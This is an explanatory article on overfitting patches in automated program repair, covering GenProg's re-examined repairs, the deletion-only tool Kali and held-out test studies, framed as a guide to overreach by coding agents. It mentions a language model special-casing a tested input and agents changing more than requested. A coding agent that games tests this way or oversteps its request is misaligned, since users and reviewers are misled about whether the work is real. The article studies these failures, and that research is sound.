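# Overfitting patches in automated program repair, and what they predict about overreach by coding agents

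## How repair tools use tests, and what makes a patch plausible, correct or overfitting

Automated program repair is the use of software to fix faults in programs. A repair tool takes a faulty program and returns a patch, which is a change to the source code. Most tools judge their patches by running the program's tests, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. According to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), this problem has shaped the field for more than a decade.

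Coding agents are language models that read a repository, edit files and run commands to carry out a request. Like the older repair tools, they run tests and revise their code based on the results. Research on the older tools may therefore help explain how agents go wrong, and in particular when they do more or less than a request called for.

Most repair tools start from the faulty program and a test suite, which is a set of inputs with checks on the program's behaviour. At least one test fails, demonstrating the fault. The others pass, and Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) explain in *Program Repair* that these represent the functionality the repair has to preserve. The tool returns one or more patches that make the whole suite pass.

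A repair tool first estimates where the fault lies, typically by looking for code that runs much more often in failing runs than in passing ones. It then builds a search space, the set of all patches it could produce for that fault. The edits are often crude, such as deleting a statement, inserting a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replacing one statement with another. The tool applies each candidate in turn, runs the tests, and stops when a candidate passes them all. Researchers call this generate-and-validate repair. Another approach, synthesis-based repair, translates the tests into a logical constraint on the missing code and uses a solver to find code that satisfies it, so the patch passes the tests by construction. In both approaches, the test suite is usually the only statement of what the program should do.

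A fuller statement of what the program should do would help, but few programs have one. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) looked at the use of contracts, which are conditions that programmers write into the code for a machine to check. In March 2014, only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the main repository of Debian, a Linux distribution, depended on the most popular Python contract library in that repository.

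### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A plausible patch passes every test in the suite the tool used to accept it. A correct patch makes the program behave as intended on all valid inputs, tested or not. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) used the first two terms to study early repair tools. *ComPass* (2026), which presents a recent method for sorting good patches from bad, still uses all three.

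The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning. In Smith and colleagues' analogy, the tests that guide a repair are the training data, and a second, independent test suite is the held-out data. A patch overfits when it passes the first suite but fails to generalise to the second.

The definitions can also be stated using sets. Let D be the set of all valid inputs, f(x) the intended output for an input x, and p(x) the patched program's output. The tests cover a finite subset T of D.

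- The patch is plausible if p(x) = f(x) for every x in T.
- It is correct if p(x) = f(x) for every x in D.
- It overfits if it is plausible and p(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one x that is in D and outside T.

Every correct patch is plausible on these definitions, provided that the tests themselves are right. However, a plausible patch can fail some test outside T, which is why *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) treats manual inspection as a necessary further step. A single failure on an input outside T proves that a plausible patch overfits, but passing more tests does not prove that it is correct unless they cover all of D.

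### A worked example

The following program is an invented example. It takes whole numbers from 1 to 255 as inputs and stores each result in a single byte, which holds whole numbers up to 255. Larger results wrap around, so 256 becomes 0 and 400 becomes 144. To prevent this, the program should reject any calculation whose result does not fit.

```python
def too_big(a, b):
    return a + b > 255

def join(a, b):          # adds two lengths
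    if too_big(a, b): return REFUSED
    return one_byte(a + b)

def area(w, h):          # multiplies two lengths
    if too_big(w, h): return REFUSED
    return one_byte(w * h)
```

The fault is in `area`, which multiplies its inputs but relies on an overflow check that adds them. The suite has three tests. The test that `area(255, 1)` returns 255 fails because the sum, 256, triggers the check, even though the product would fit. The tests that `area(10, 20)` returns 200 and `join(10, 20)` returns 30 both pass. Here are four possible patches.

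```diff
# Patch 1: delete the check (in area)
-    if too_big(w, h): return REFUSED

# Patch 2: special-case the tested input (at the top of area)
+    if w == 255 and h == 1: return 255

# Patch 3: correct the condition (in area)
-    if too_big(w, h): return REFUSED
+    if w * h > 255: return REFUSED

# Patch 4: correct it in the shared function (in too_big)
-    return a + b > 255
+    return a * b > 255
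```

All four pass all three tests. Each function takes only 65,025 possible pairs of inputs, so errors on the rest can be counted. The original `area` is wrong on 30,932 pairs, because it rejects two that fit and accepts 30,930 that do not.

| Patch | Tests passed | Faulty inputs repaired | Sound inputs broken | An untested input that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete the check | 3 of 3 | 2 | 32,638 | `area(200, 200)` returns 64; it should refuse |
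| 2. Special-case the input | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | `area(1, 255)` refuses; it should return 255 |
| 3. Correct the condition | 3 of 3 | 30,932 | 0 | None |
| 4. Change the shared function | 3 of 3 | 30,932 | 30,932 | `join(20, 20)` refuses; it should return 40 |

Only patch 3 is correct, but all four pass the tests, so a tool that stops at the first passing candidate will return whichever it tries first.

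Patch 1 is based on a real case in libtiff, a library for reading TIFF image files. Its check for integer overflow was coded incorrectly. One test made the check fire when it should not have, and no test relied on it to fire when it should. Qi and colleagues found that the generated patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole from an earlier version of the library. According to the US government's record of that hole, NVD's *CVE-2006-2025 Detail*, an attacker could use a crafted image to cause a denial of service and possibly run their own code. Most of the plausible patches in Qi and colleagues' study also deleted functionality.

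A language model has produced a patch similar to Patch 2. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) describes a fault in jsoup, a Java library for processing HTML, where the failing test contained the tag "src". The model's patch worked for "src" but did not fix the fault more generally.

### Incomplete fixing and regression introduction

Patches 1, 2 and 4 all overfit, but they fail in different ways. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes the difference by dividing the program's inputs into two domains. The buggy domain, I_bug, contains the inputs on which the original program is wrong, and the correct domain, I_correct, contains the rest. A perfect patch corrects the program's behavior on all of I_bug and breaks nothing in I_correct.

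Incomplete fixing means that the patch repairs only some of the inputs in I_bug. Regression introduction means that the patch breaks at least one input in I_correct. Yu and colleagues call a patch with only the first problem A-overfitting, a patch with only the second B-overfitting, and a patch with both AB-overfitting. Patch 2 is an extreme case of A-overfitting, since it repairs only the input in the failing test. Patch 4 is B-overfitting, because it repairs `area` completely but damages `join`. Patch 1 is AB-overfitting. The same two categories of problem appear in earlier work on patches by human programmers.

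Even when the fault and the repair method stay the same, the kind of overfitting can depend on which inputs the tests use. Yu and colleagues give the example of a function that should take one branch when x is a whole number from 1 to 7 and another branch for all other whole numbers. The faulty version goes wrong at 5, 6 and 7. With tests at 0, 1, 7 and 10, a synthesis-based tool may produce the condition 0 < x < 10, which repairs all three faulty inputs but breaks 8 and 9. With tests at 0, 1, 6 and 8, it may produce 0 < x < 7, which breaks nothing but leaves 7 unrepaired. If the test at 0 is moved to −1, the tool may produce −1 < x < 7, which leaves 7 unrepaired and also breaks 0.

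Evaluations of coding agents make a similar distinction between tests. A reproduction test fails on the faulty version and passes after the fix, while regression tests check behaviour that should not change. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the results of the two separately, because a reproduction test may cover only one example of the required behaviour, and a patch can pass it while breaking something else.

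*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines a correct patch as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". If we apply this definition to requests to agents, incomplete fixing is a kind of underreach, because the patch does less than the request called for, and regression introduction is a kind of overreach, because the patch changes or removes more than it called for. A deletion patch can be both. For example, patch 1 leaves 30,930 faulty inputs unrepaired and breaks 32,638 sound ones.

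This is an interpretation, and it fits imperfectly because regression concerns a program's behaviour, while overreach depends on what somebody asked for. An agent that reorganises five unrelated files without altering any output has overreached but introduced no regression. The size of an edit is not a good guide either, since patch 4 changes a single character and disables much of a function that the failing test never exercised. Only evidence about agents can show whether they err in these two ways and whether gaps in the tests are the reason.

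### The oracle problem

The definition of a correct patch relies on f, the intended output for every input, but for most programs nobody has written f down. An oracle is whatever is used instead to decide whether an output is right, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is called the oracle problem. According to Wu and colleagues, the usual candidates in program repair are an existing test assertion, a new test written from the requirements, a reference implementation, or a human reviewer's judgement.

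The problem limits how much generating more tests can help. Software can easily produce new inputs, but each one needs an expected output, and standard test generators take that output from the program's current behaviour. If the program is faulty, some of the new tests will have wrong expected outputs. In the example above, a generator that tried `area(20, 20)` would record 144 as the right answer. Its tests could catch patch 1, which no longer refuses `area(200, 200)`, and patch 4, which refuses `join(20, 20)`. But they could also reject patch 3, the correct one, for refusing `area(20, 20)`, while patch 2 would pass nearly all of them. Yu and colleagues found this limit in their own experiment, where generated tests helped against regressions but did little against incomplete fixing.

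Researchers who evaluate repair tools often use the developers' own fix, the reference patch, as the standard for correctness. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) reports that analysts usually label a generated patch correct if it is identical to the human one or if they consider it equivalent in meaning. The analysts are typically the researchers who built the tool, and they do not always agree. Three tools, Arja, DeepRepair and jGenProg, produced the same patch for the fault Chart-3. Arja's analysts called it correct, DeepRepair's called it overfitting, and jGenProg's labelled it unknown. A later panel of outside experts also called it overfitting. After exchanging emails with Ye and colleagues, the DeepRepair and jGenProg researchers agreed that the patch was correct.

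A reference patch is also an imperfect standard, because it includes choices that the requirement never specified. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of the 177 patches that reviewers judged correct differed in their text from the developers' version. Comparing behaviour instead of text accepts more of these valid alternatives, but it can still reject one that handles some unspecified input differently. Qi and colleagues concede that in some cases the correctness of a patch is "not even well defined", although they consider it clear for the faults they examined. Published overfitting rates all depend on such judgements of correctness.

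### Overfitting and training contamination

Another reason to distrust a language model's good test score is that its training data may have included benchmark material, such as the fault and its fix. Wu and colleagues call this training contamination and distinguish it from overfitting, in which a patch passes the checks used to accept it but does not generalise beyond them.

The example shows how contamination differs from overfitting. Suppose a model has already seen the program with patch 3 and reproduces that patch from memory. The patch is correct, and no additional test will find anything wrong with it, but it is doubtful whether this success shows that the model can repair unfamiliar programs. Now suppose a model has never seen the program and returns patch 1. There is no contamination, but the patch passes the tests despite being wrong. Overfitting doesn't require a trained model,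 since the tools that Smith and colleagues tested used genetic or random search and their patches overfitted too.

The two problems also need different checks. Tests outside T can expose patch 1, but checking for contamination requires examining the model's training data or using faults too recent to be in it. Hiding the tests during repair is not enough, because a hidden test may concern code that was already in the training data.

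## GenProg's reported repairs and their re-examination, 2009 to 2015

GenProg is a generate-and-validate repair tool for C programs. Its developers introduced it in 2009 and reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of the 105 faults in a new benchmark. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches behind that figure. Most did not pass the benchmark's own tests, and nearly all the rest worked by removing code. GenProg had found a correct patch for only two of the 105 faults.

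### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg uses genetic programming, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, favours the better ones, and varies and recombines them over several generations. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) described a version that could handle programs with millions of lines.

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1.0. A statement that both failing and passing tests execute gets 0.1, and one that no test executes gets 0.
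2. It creates 40 candidate patches, each with one random edit. To make an edit, it picks a statement at random, in proportion to the weights. It then deletes the statement, inserts another statement in front of it, or replaces it with another statement, with equal probability.
3. It applies each candidate to the program and runs all the failing tests and a random tenth of the passing ones. The candidate's score, or fitness, is P + 2N, where P is the number of originally passing tests that it still passes and N is the number of originally failing tests that it now passes.
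4. It selects parents, favouring candidates with high scores, and recombines them in pairs. Each patch is a list of edits. GenProg joins the two parents' lists and drops each edit with a probability of one half, which gives one child. Joining the lists in the opposite order gives a second child.
5. Every parent and child receives one more random edit, and together they form the next generation.
6. Candidates with the highest possible score on the sample go through the whole test suite. GenProg stops at the first candidate that passes every test, or gives up after ten generations or 12 hours.

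GenProg inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that the code needed for a repair often exists there already. It can copy a statement only if at least one test executes it and all its variables are in scope at the new location. This restriction saves time because fewer candidate patches fail to compile.

GenProg could go wrong on a C version of the invented `area` function from the previous section. Only the failing test executes the line `return REFUSED`, so that line gets a weight of 1.0. The check around it gets 0.1, because a passing test executes it too. GenProg is therefore most likely to edit `return REFUSED`. If it deletes that line, `area(255, 1)` continues to the multiplication and returns 255, and all three tests pass. Replacing the line with a copy of `return one_byte(w * h)`, or inserting the copy before it, has the same effect. All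 three edits amount to patch 1, which removes the protection against overflow. The correct patch needs the condition `w * h > 255`, which appears nowhere in the faulty program, so GenProg cannot build it.

### The 2012 claim and two later tools

Le Goues and colleagues took their 105 faults from eight open-source programs with a combined 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They searched each program's history for revisions that made it pass a test it had failed before, and treated the earlier version as faulty. This method finds problems that developers considered worth fixing, but it also picks up deliberate changes to what a program does. Qi and colleagues later concluded that 36 of the 105 "faults" came from such changes and were not bugs.

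GenProg returned patches for 55 of the 105 bugs. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average, and the whole experiment cost $7.32 in cloud computing per success. Most of the patches were for two programs: the interpreter for the PHP programming language (28 of 44 bugs) and the image library libtiff (17 of 24).

In this count, a "repair" was a patch that GenProg's testing scripts had accepted. When Le Goues and colleagues let every search run to its end, GenProg produced 318 distinct patches. They did not inspect all of them by hand, but they compared two in detail with the developers' own fixes. Based on this comparison, they suggested that GenProg's repairs often did the same job as human ones while neglecting qualities that the tests did not measure, such as memory use. They also wrote that developers would have to inspect and validate the patches. One engineer they consulted was Robert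 O'Callahan, who led work on the Firefox browser's layout engine. He called the cost "incredibly cheap" if it carried over to his project, but warned that a fix had to be the right one.

Two later tools, RSRepair and AE, kept GenProg's edits and much of its testing machinery but searched differently. RSRepair tries patches at random instead of building new candidates from the better earlier ones. Its developers ran it on 24 of the 55 faults that GenProg had reportedly repaired, and reported patches for all 24, found in fewer attempts than GenProg needed. AE considers only single-edit patches and tries them all systematically, skipping any that its analysis shows to be equivalent to one already tried. Its developers reported patches for 54 of the 105 faults.

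### Patches that failed the tests

A generate-and-validate tool should return only plausible patches, meaning those that give correct results on every input in the test suite. To check whether these tools did, Qi and colleagues downloaded the published patches, applied each one, recompiled the program, ran the tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, which came from ten runs per fault, only 110 were plausible. For 37 of the 55 faults, GenProg had no plausible patch.

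Qi and colleagues traced the problem to weak proxies, their term for acceptance tests that check an easier property instead of the program's output. Here the tests checked the exit code, a number that a program passes to the operating system when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success.

In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the library's tools finished with exit code 0, so a patched tool could write a ruined image and still pass. GenProg accepted 155 patches for libtiff, 137 of which were implausible. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers, not GenProg's, had written these scripts.

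With PHP, a patch could change the behaviour of the script that was testing it. The PHP developers wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg's test harness, the program that runs the tests and reports the results to GenProg, ran that script with the patched interpreter when it should have used a standard copy. The harness also checked only eight bits of the result and accepted the patch if they were all zero. It would therefore accept a patch that made the interpreter quit early with exit code 0, and it could accept one that made the interpreter crash while running the script.

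The slides for Qi, Long and colleagues' 2015 conference talk, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*, describe a patch that GenProg's harness accepted even though it reduced the PHP interpreter to a main function that only exited with code 0. Of the 196 patches for PHP, only 29 were plausible, and these covered 5 of the 28 faults that GenProg had reportedly repaired. All 304 implausible patches were for PHP or libtiff.

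These patches were accepted because of errors in the code that ran and scored the tests. They are not overfitting patches in the strict sense, because an overfitting patch does pass the tests. The remedy is also different, since a research team can correct a faulty script without knowing anything more about what the program should do.

RSRepair used the same testing infrastructure as GenProg and had the same problem. Only 5 of the 75 RSRepair patches for libtiff that Qi and colleagues examined were plausible. For AE, 5 of 17 libtiff patches and 7 of 22 PHP patches were plausible. The errors may also explain a discrepancy in the earlier literature. In the evaluation of PAR, another repair tool, a version of GenProg for Java produced patches for only 16 of 119 faults (13%), compared with the 52% reported for C programs in GenProg's own evaluation.

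### The correct patches

Qi and colleagues then examined each plausible patch in context to decide whether it was correct. For every patch they judged wrong, they produced a test that the patch failed and the developers' version passed, so readers can check the judgment by running the test.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Faults reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
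| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Faults with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Faults with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to a deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |

The RSRepair figures cover the first five patches for each fault, out of 100 runs, so they are less complete than the others.

All three tools found correct patches for the same two faults, one in Python and one in PHP. The Python "fault" was one of the deliberate changes. The old code correctly supported dates with two-digit years, and Python's developers had decided to drop that support. GenProg deleted the same `if` statement as they did. This patch was one of two that GenProg's developers had compared in detail with human fixes in 2012. According to Qi and colleagues, the other patch in that comparison came from a run in which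 human annotations had guided the search. The correct PHP patches deleted an obsolete check.

AE's third correct patch repaired PHP's handling of web addresses that contain question marks. Qi and colleagues explain that AE copied an existing `if` block to a later point in the code, where it did the same work as the block PHP's developers had added. The patch shows that copying code can work as GenProg's developers had hoped, but this was the only one of the 105 faults for which any of the three tools produced a correct patch that adds behaviour.

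### Repair by deletion

Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion, as were 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. They counted a patch as a deletion if it had the same effect as removing one statement or block, or as inserting one `return` or `exit`. Counting patches gives extra weight to faults for which a tool produced many, but the pattern also holds when counting by fault. According to their slides, those figures were 14 of 18 for GenProg and 8 of 10 for RSRepair.

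Many of these patches did not look like deletions. GenProg can combine several edits, and some of its patches were long even though their overall effect was to stop one piece of code from running. AE's developers designed it to recognise equivalent patches, but its analysis relied on fairly shallow signs, such as identical text or code that can never run. They did not report that these patches amounted to deletions.

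Qi and colleagues describe a common scenario behind the deletions, in which one test exercises a faulty case in a feature and no other test exercises that feature. Removing the feature makes the failing test pass without causing any other test to fail.

The generated patches could cause serious damage. Some patches for libtiff removed an overflow check and reopened an old security hole. In fbc, a compiler for the BASIC language, a check against writing past the end of a memory buffer was too strict, and the patches removed it altogether, so the buffer could overflow. Other patches disabled ordinary functions. One left the compression program gzip able to decompress only empty files, and another prevented PHP from setting the elements of an associative array, a basic data structure in the language, to whole numbers.

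Some incorrect patches removed code that gives variables their initial values, so the program read whatever was already in memory. The leftover value might let the tests pass on one machine but not on another.

Not every deletion was harmful on balance. Some patches kept a program from releasing memory too early by deleting the code that released it. The program then uses more and more memory, but it may run for a long time before this matters. Qi and colleagues note that human developers sometimes use the same fix. In another case, the web server lighttpd would not start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patches removed that restriction.

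The habit went back to the first version of GenProg. In the longer account of the work, Qi and colleagues go through the patches from two papers of 2009, which covered 11 programs. Nine of the patches were wrong, and nine deleted functionality. The two correct ones were for small demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines. Examples of the wrong ones include:

- In nullhttpd, a web server with an exploitable memory fault, the patch removed the code that recognises POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. The server then answered every such request with an error.
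- In one version of look, a program that searches a file for lines with a given beginning, the patch made the program exit before printing anything. All its tests expected no output, so it passed them.
- In uniq, which removes repeated lines, the patched program treated every input file as empty. The test scripts checked only the exit code.
- In indent, which tidies the layout of C code, the patched program often stopped at the first opening brace and discarded the rest of the file.

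Human evaluation did not necessarily expose such errors. In an earlier study, developers answered questions about code containing GenProg's patches. The study concluded that developers could maintain this code as accurately as human-patched code and with less effort. Qi and colleagues find this less surprising given that most of the patches delete code, which leaves less to understand. The published study gave no indication of whether any participant had noticed that the patches were wrong.

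### Kali, a tool that only removes functionality

If nearly all of GenProg's successes were deletions, a tool that could do nothing else should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built one, called Kali, to test this. It makes three kinds of edit:

- It redirects a branch, by fixing the condition of an `if` statement as always true or always false.
- It inserts a `return` in front of a statement, so that the function ends early. If the function returns a whole number, Kali tries both 0 and −1. If it returns a pointer, which is the address of something in memory, Kali returns the null pointer.
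- It removes a statement, along with anything nested inside it.

Kali, as Qi and colleagues describe it, first ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the fault. It puts statements that more failing tests execute first. It breaks ties in favor of the statement that fewer passing tests execute, then the one that runs later in the failing tests. Kali keeps the top 500 statements from anywhere in the program, whereas GenProg needed a developer to name the source file to patch.

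Kali's search involves no randomness. It tries every branch redirection first, then every inserted `return`, and finally every removal, in ranked order within each group. It runs the failing tests before the passing ones and drops a candidate at the first failure. On the `area` example, it would set the overflow check's condition to always false, pass all three tests, and stop with a patch equivalent to patch 1.

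Qi and colleagues ran Kali on all 105 faults with corrected test scripts. It found plausible patches for 27 faults and correct patches for 3, matching AE and beating GenProg's 18 and 2. For each fault with a plausible patch, Kali's search covered at most 1,700 candidates, while the earlier tools appear to have had search spaces in the tens of thousands. Most of its patches took minutes to find, and a complete search that found nothing took less than seven hours.

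Even the improved scripts could not fully compare libtiff's output images, because parts of the files vary from run to run. Qi and colleagues therefore inspected the outputs by eye and rejected seven of Kali's libtiff patches, leaving five. Kali's total of 27 thus depends partly on human judgment.

Two of Kali's three correct patches were the Python and PHP deletions that the other tools had also found. The third fixed a PHP fault that lost the result of joining two pieces of text when the first piece was empty. The patch forced the program to take the other branch of an `if` statement, which had exactly the same effect as the developers' fix.

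Qi and colleagues built Kali partly as a baseline and do not recommend it for producing repairs. Because Kali cannot add logic to a program, its 27 plausible patches show how many of these faults a tool could stop the tests from detecting without supplying anything new. On this benchmark, GenProg's recombination of edits and AE's equivalence analysis brought no measurable advantage over Kali.

They do see a use for Kali in diagnosis. Of its 24 plausible but wrong patches, 13 changed the same line as the developers' fix and another 5 the same function. If removing a check makes the failure go away, a developer learns something about where the fault is, provided that nobody mistakes the patch for a repair.

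### Reruns with stronger tests

GenProg's incorrect patches had passed the tests it was given, so Qi and colleagues checked whether better tests would lead to better patches. They corrected the PHP harness, made the libtiff scripts check the images, and added the new tests that had exposed GenProg's plausible but wrong patches. They then repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seed.

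These reruns produced 13 new patches for one fault in libtiff and one in lighttpd. All 13 passed the stronger tests but were wrong. Qi and colleagues wrote two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

GenProg stops as soon as it accepts a patch, so the faulty scripts might have lowered the original counts by ending some searches before they reached a good patch. In the first round, however, correcting the scripts yielded no plausible patches for the 37 faults that originally had none. Both faults with new patches already had plausible ones in the original results.

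Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the final result, and both may be true. One is that GenProg's search space contains too few correct patches. As evidence, they note that the search space of SPR, a newer repair tool with a wider range of edits, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's. They also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers in six projects, which found that only 3% to 17% of the changes could be assembled entirely from existing lines of code.

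The other explanation is that GenProg's search has almost nothing to guide it. Genetic search builds on partial successes, which must score better than failures. Most of these faults have only one failing test. The unpatched program already passes all the others, so the only possible improvement is to pass that last test, which ends the search. Without intermediate scores, the search becomes little better than random, which fits the report that RSRepair's random search found patches faster.

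Two of the four researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had developed SPR, so they had an interest in showing that GenProg's search space was too small. However, the reruns do not depend on the comparison with SPR, and the tests and patches are public. The benchmark is a more important limit. GenProg's developers chose it, so it was not picked to make GenProg look bad, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting code would succeed less often if the tests covered more of the faulty features. They point to a separate evaluation of GenProg, Kali and a third tool on Java programs, in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches were undoubtedly correct. Smith and colleagues also found overfitting in GenProg's patches when they checked them with held-out tests.

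The stronger tests were still useful in the rerun. They prevented every wrong patch that GenProg would otherwise have returned, which protected anyone who might have installed one, but they could not make GenProg produce a correct patch that was outside its reach.

### The response from GenProg's developers

GenProg's developers knew about the problems in their testing scripts and were working on them when Qi and colleagues submitted their paper. The developers' revised benchmark also appeared in 2015, in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, by Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues. It expanded the original 105 faults to 185, in nine programs. It also added guarantees that a program with plainly degenerate behaviour, such as crashing on launch, should not pass any of the tests, and that the order in which a tool tries candidates should not affect the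 results. They wrote that these guarantees gave more confidence that patches were not degenerate, "especially compared to previous evaluations", citing their own 2012 study as the example.

The corrections were incomplete. Qi and colleagues reported that when they submitted their paper, the harness no longer accepted crashes, but the patched PHP interpreter still ran its own tests and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code. Le Goues and colleagues explained that they had kept PHP's testing framework to respect its developers' intentions and had worked around its limitations as well as they could.

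Le Goues and colleagues also published new baseline results, in which GenProg produced patches that the scripts accepted for 90 of the 185 faults. The libtiff figure was again 17 of 24, although Qi and colleagues had found plausible GenProg patches for only three libtiff faults. This suggests the weak proxy was still in use. Le Goues and colleagues presented the results as a reference point for other researchers and chose not to examine them in detail, so the accepted patches may not be correct repairs.

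Ten years later, the four researchers who had created GenProg offered a broader defence in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They agree that tests are only a partial specification, but do not address the 2015 counts. They argue that researchers' standards for judging patches have become stricter since 2012, and that comparison with the developers' fix is probably too restrictive.

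One example is a GenProg patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server that attackers could disable with a certain kind of request. The patch removed a faulty loop that checked very large request tags, the numbers that identify a request's type. As a side effect, the server could no longer handle tags above 127, a limit that the developers' fix did not have. But OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behaved identically in practice.

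Le Goues and colleagues also argue that deletion can be acceptable, depending on how the patch will be used. For a 2012 article, they used GenProg to patch a vulnerable PHP text-replacement function on a web server. The patch closed the vulnerability but disabled replacements of a single character. When they replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests, the share of responses that differed, even by one byte, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that losing a rarely used function may be justified if the vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available.

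This argument is reasonable for emergencies, and the 2015 analysis did fail to measure how often users would encounter the damage. The argument is weaker for the other cases. Recorded traffic can show that few people use a function, but it is a poor measure of a security check's value, because the check matters only during an attack. The libtiff and fbc patches removed such checks. A version of gzip that cannot decompress files would be unacceptable under any estimate of typical use.

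### Why tests that suit developers fail a repair tool

Both groups explain the weakness of the tests in much the same way. Qi and colleagues argue that a test suite with limited coverage may be adequate for human developers, because they understand the application more broadly and want their patches to be correct. Le Goues and colleagues observe that many test suites assume cooperative developers and do not rule out pathological behaviour. They describe a common kind of test that searches a program's output for a known piece of bad text, so a program that prints nothing will pass.

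The gzip patch is an example. A developer repairing one mishandled case in decompression would not deliberately remove decompression, so the project can manage without a test for its removal. The project's tests cover mistakes that its developers might plausibly make, and the developers avoid others because they know what gzip is for. GenProg has no information about gzip's purpose beyond those tests, which do not distinguish between repairing decompression and removing it.

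Part of the problem is how little of the code the tests run. Le Goues and colleagues found that the tests executed 25% of the statements in libtiff's faulty modules and 34% in gzip's. For PHP the share was 80%, but GenProg's patches still included deletions that broke standard features. Tests that execute a line don't protect it from deletion unless one of them checks what the line contributes.

Earlier researchers had asked why GenProg could repair a fault with a line or two when human developers had needed a much more complex change. Qi and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer that the short patches were not repairs, and that the developers' changes were complex because the faults required it.

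Qi and colleagues conclude that repair tools need richer search spaces, better search methods and information beyond the tests. They give the example of ClearView, an older tool that Rinard had helped to develop. ClearView monitors a program during normal use and infers conditions that always hold, such as a variable never being negative. When an attack violates one of these conditions, it tries patches that enforce the condition and checks which ones keep the program running properly. An opposing team of security experts tested it on ten vulnerabilities in Firefox. ClearView patched seven during the exercise and two more after its developers had changed its configuration and given it more normal behaviour to learn from. The patched browsers also correctly handled 57 ordinary web pages that were new to ClearView. At least four of the nine patches were correct, although the developers had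 aimed only to keep the browser running under attack.

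## How often patches overfit, and why, 2015 to 2020

Qi and colleagues judged patches by reading them and writing a test to expose each wrong one. This takes a lot of expert time, and reviewers can disagree. In the same year, Smith and colleagues measured overfitting by giving a repair tool one test suite and judging its patches with another.

### Held-out tests on student programs

This design needs programs with two thorough, independent test suites, which large projects rarely have. Smith and colleagues used homework from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments were small (the instructor's solutions had 13 to 24 lines) and included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions from the students' successive submissions.

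The course instructor had written one suite, called a black-box suite, from the assignments' requirements, without relying on the code of any solution. Smith and colleagues made a second, white-box suite by running KLEE, a test generator, on the instructor's solutions and adding tests by hand until the suite covered every branch. Each suite had 6 to 10 tests per program.

In the main experiment, the black-box tests guided the repair and the white-box tests served as held-out tests. The researchers ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (also called RSRepair) on the 778 versions that failed some black-box tests and passed others. They gave each tool either the whole black-box suite or a random 25%, 50% or 75% of it, and tried each combination of version and suite size 20 times with different random seeds, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool. GenProg patched 466 of the 778 versions at least once, and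 TrpAutoRepair patched 444.

The median GenProg patch passed all the tests used to guide the repair but only 75.0% of the held-out tests (mean 68.7%). The median TrpAutoRepair patch also passed 75.0% of the held-out tests (mean 72.1%). Each program had few held-out tests, so a typical patch failed about two of them.

A patched program that passes 75% of the held-out tests may still be better than the original, so Smith and colleagues also compared each program before and after repair. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them, and GenProg's average gain was close to zero. TrpAutoRepair tended to do more damage the better the original program was. These results are a bad sign for practical use, because software that people rely on usually passes nearly all its tests.

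Larger samples of the black-box suite led to better patches, but the relationship was weak. The origin of the tests mattered more. The patches generalised much less well when the researchers swapped the two suites, using KLEE's tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to judge it.

One student's median program shows how this can happen. It handled five of the six possible orders of three different numbers a, b and c, but returned nothing for the sixth. Guided by the white-box suite, GenProg fixed the sixth case by adding a line that returned c whenever b was less than a and removing part of an earlier condition.

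| Order of the inputs | In the white-box suite? | Student's program | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < b < c | Yes | Right | Right |
| a < c < b | Yes | Right | Right |
| b < c < a | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| b < a < c | No | Right | Wrong |
| c < a < b | No | Right | Right |
| c < b < a | No | Right | Wrong |

The white-box suite had six tests, but half of them used repeated numbers, so it covered only three of the six possible orders. It still reached every branch of the instructor's solution. The instructor had designed the black-box suite around the different cases in the assignment. It covered all six orders, and this patch would have failed it. GenProg, run on the same white-box tests with another random seed, found a patch that gives the right answer for every input. Both patches were plausible, and the random seed determined which one GenProg returned.

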